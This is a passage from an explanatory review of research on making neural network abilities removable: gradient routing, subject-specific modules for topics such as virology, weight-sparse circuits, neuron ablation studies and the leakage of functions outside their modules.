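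They also trained an agent to reach diamond squares and avoid ghost squares in a grid, with one expert network for each kind of square. The trainers could see the type of only some squares, and the agent knew which squares those were. When the agent reached a visible square, the update changed only the matching expert. After training, they steered the agent by using only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares visible, this agent did about as well as conventionally trained agents with 30%. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts the trainers could see and to seek out nearby ghosts they could not see.

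Masking can also change the size of the updates to the remaining weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning of language models, adding one set of weights to keep and another to remove. When a training example shows unwanted behaviour, the update skips the weights to keep and is doubled for the weights to remove, because blocking one set would otherwise halve the total training signal on average.

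### Removing a subject from a language model

Cloud and colleagues tested the removal of virology knowledge from a language model with 700 million parameters. They chose 20 related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and restricted the updates from these tokens to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted these units, trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair it, and then retrained it on two biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The table shows the increase in loss compared with the intact model.

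| Text | After deleting the units | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the units alone damaged general text more than biology, so at that stage the units were not a virology module. The selective effect appeared only after the repair. An increase of 0.18 means the model's probability for the correct token is about 17% lower on average, compared with 3% for an increase of 0.03. The remaining gap is evidence that the deleted units held some biology, but the last column alone gives too favourable an impression of the ablation.

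Shilov and colleagues avoid the need for repair after ablation by training the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, which they set to zero on a portion of the general text. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads (units that combine information from different tokens) and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Deleting these raised the loss on biology above that of a model trained without any biology articles. The method's effect on general knowledge was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training compute.

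Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They add a small module to every layer for each specialised subject. Text on a subject passes through the shared core and that subject's module. This text always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time. Deleting a module should then leave a model similar to one never trained on the subject.

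They measure performance by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a test with children's stories, removing one topic with modules gave a ratio of 0.61 on that topic, and training on data filtered to exclude it gave 0.65. Complete removal doesn't reduce the ratio to zero, because general knowledge of English helps with any story. The ratio for a retained topic was 0.99 with either method, and the ratio for the other stories was 0.94 with modules and 0.96 with filtered data.

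A model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp again gave results close to those of training on filtered data. Filtering needs a new training run for each combination of subjects, so five versions of the model take five times as much training as one. The pattern continued from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues trained only one network of each kind at the two largest sizes. The largest network with modules also did better on virology than the trend suggests, which they attribute to how its training settings interact with its size.

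A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. It trains a core model without the specialised subjects, freezes it, then trains a small add-on for each subject. Gradient routing was better when several subjects were switched on at once. Performance on virology declined with all the add-ons active but stayed the same with all the routed modules active.

### Groups without human names

Sparsity can also make a network easier to divide without anyone choosing the groups. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar overall loss. Deleting a circuit's units severely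 impaired its task, which shows that the task needs the circuit. A claim of functional modularity would also require evidence that other tasks keep working after the deletion.

Even single weights may be interpretable in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights, a much larger share than in dense models. But a weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may be incomplete.

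Another method finds groups from the activity of a trained network. It records the activity of every neuron on every token in a table A, then approximates A as a product, A ≈ FC. Each column of F is a weighted group of neurons, and C records how active each group is on each token. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond to months, and neurons 2 and 3 respond to numbers. The groups are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and a token that involves both gives activities of 1, 2 and 1. Deleting the month group's neurons would also damage the number group, because neuron 2 belongs to both. The analyst has to choose the number of groups and name each one.

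Training a network to keep its clusters separate doesn't necessarily give them separate functions. According to Roland and colleagues, Golechha and co-authors trained networks in 2025 with a loss that encourages clusters to interact less. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

### Languages but not school subjects

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, August 2026 preprint) studies which groups arise in language models without any routing. It needs careful reading. One entry in its reference list is titled "Title to be filled in", and some of its section references are broken. The share of the maximum damage attributed to 2% of the neurons is about 94% in one place and 72% in another. All the experiments use one random seed.

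The researchers examined three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each neuron, they calculated what share of its average activity came from each of four kinds of text. A neuron equally active on all four kinds has a share of 25% for each. When the kinds were English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons had a share above 60% for one kind. When the kinds were academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, none of the 939,008 neurons had a share that high.

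They then switched off the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each kind of text, and compared the damage with that from switching off an equal number of random neurons. For languages and code, the loss on the matching text rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.4, depending on the model, and hardly changed on the other texts. This is a large effect, and the comparison with random neurons makes it more convincing.

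The result for subjects is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as flat across subjects, with at most 2.4 times as much damage to the matching subject as to the others. But the average damage was 0.121 to 0.181 for matching subjects and 0.031 to 0.076 for the others, so the model with the 0.031 value must have a ratio of at least 3.9 (0.121/0.031). The subject groups may therefore be weakly selective.

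A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85% of the time. This is decoding from activations, not from weights, and it is compatible with the absence of a removable part. Suppose b is a signal about biology and p one about physics, and two neurons have the activities

h₁ = b + p and h₂ = b − p

Half the sum of the activities is exactly b, so a classifier can read it off, but deleting either neuron damages both subjects.

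Armstrong and colleagues conclude that removable groups form only where the training data separate into different kinds of tokens, as languages do. This conclusion is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. It also applies only to ordinary training, since labels can separate subjects written in the same language, as they did in the routed modules for virology and nuclear physics.

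### Conditions that defeat a module

The most basic obstacle is that different abilities share features. When Armstrong and colleagues switched off the neurons that preferred program code, the models scored 16 to 24 percentage points lower on mathematical word problems than when random neurons were switched off. (With only 150 problems, each score has a standard error of up to about 4 points.) These neurons evidently serve mathematics too, so "code" is too narrow a name for them. Similarly, a virology module would have to include much of general biology or leave part of the ability in the core. Roland and colleagues note that no method may be able to separate two abilities cleanly if they overlap enough.

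If single neurons have several functions, the only difficulty may be choosing what to delete. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the average of h₁ and h₂ from both leaves p and −p, which removes biology and keeps physics intact. The removable part is then a direction in the activity of many neurons, which a human-defined list of neurons cannot describe. Concept whitening rotates a layer's axes for a similar reason, but a correctly named axis can still contain other information, a problem called concept leakage.

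When labels are incomplete, the function can develop outside its module. Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing removed knowledge of forest stories more effectively than filtering whenever some of those stories lacked a label, but it worsened performance on other stories. A design with completely separate experts for the two kinds of story failed unless every label was present. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better.

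To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to a module, but left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the module, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. It fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These figures are probably too optimistic for two branches of biology, because Spanish and English use largely different words and are unusually easy to separate.

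Ablation results can be misleading when the rest of the network contains a copy of the module's function. If the copy is active, deleting the module changes little, even though the module does what its name suggests. If the copy is inactive, the ability seems to vanish but returns after a little training. To test for inactive copies, Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on biology. The model without its biology module needed 350 steps to recover, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model that had learned biology normally and was then trained to suppress it recovered in 50 steps.

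Copies are especially likely when researchers add a module to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this problem in models that send each token to a few of many expert networks. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. General text passes only through the original experts, so that the hazardous knowledge they already contain is no longer reinforced and fades. Deleting the new experts and then retraining the model on hazardous text would show how much of the old copy remains.
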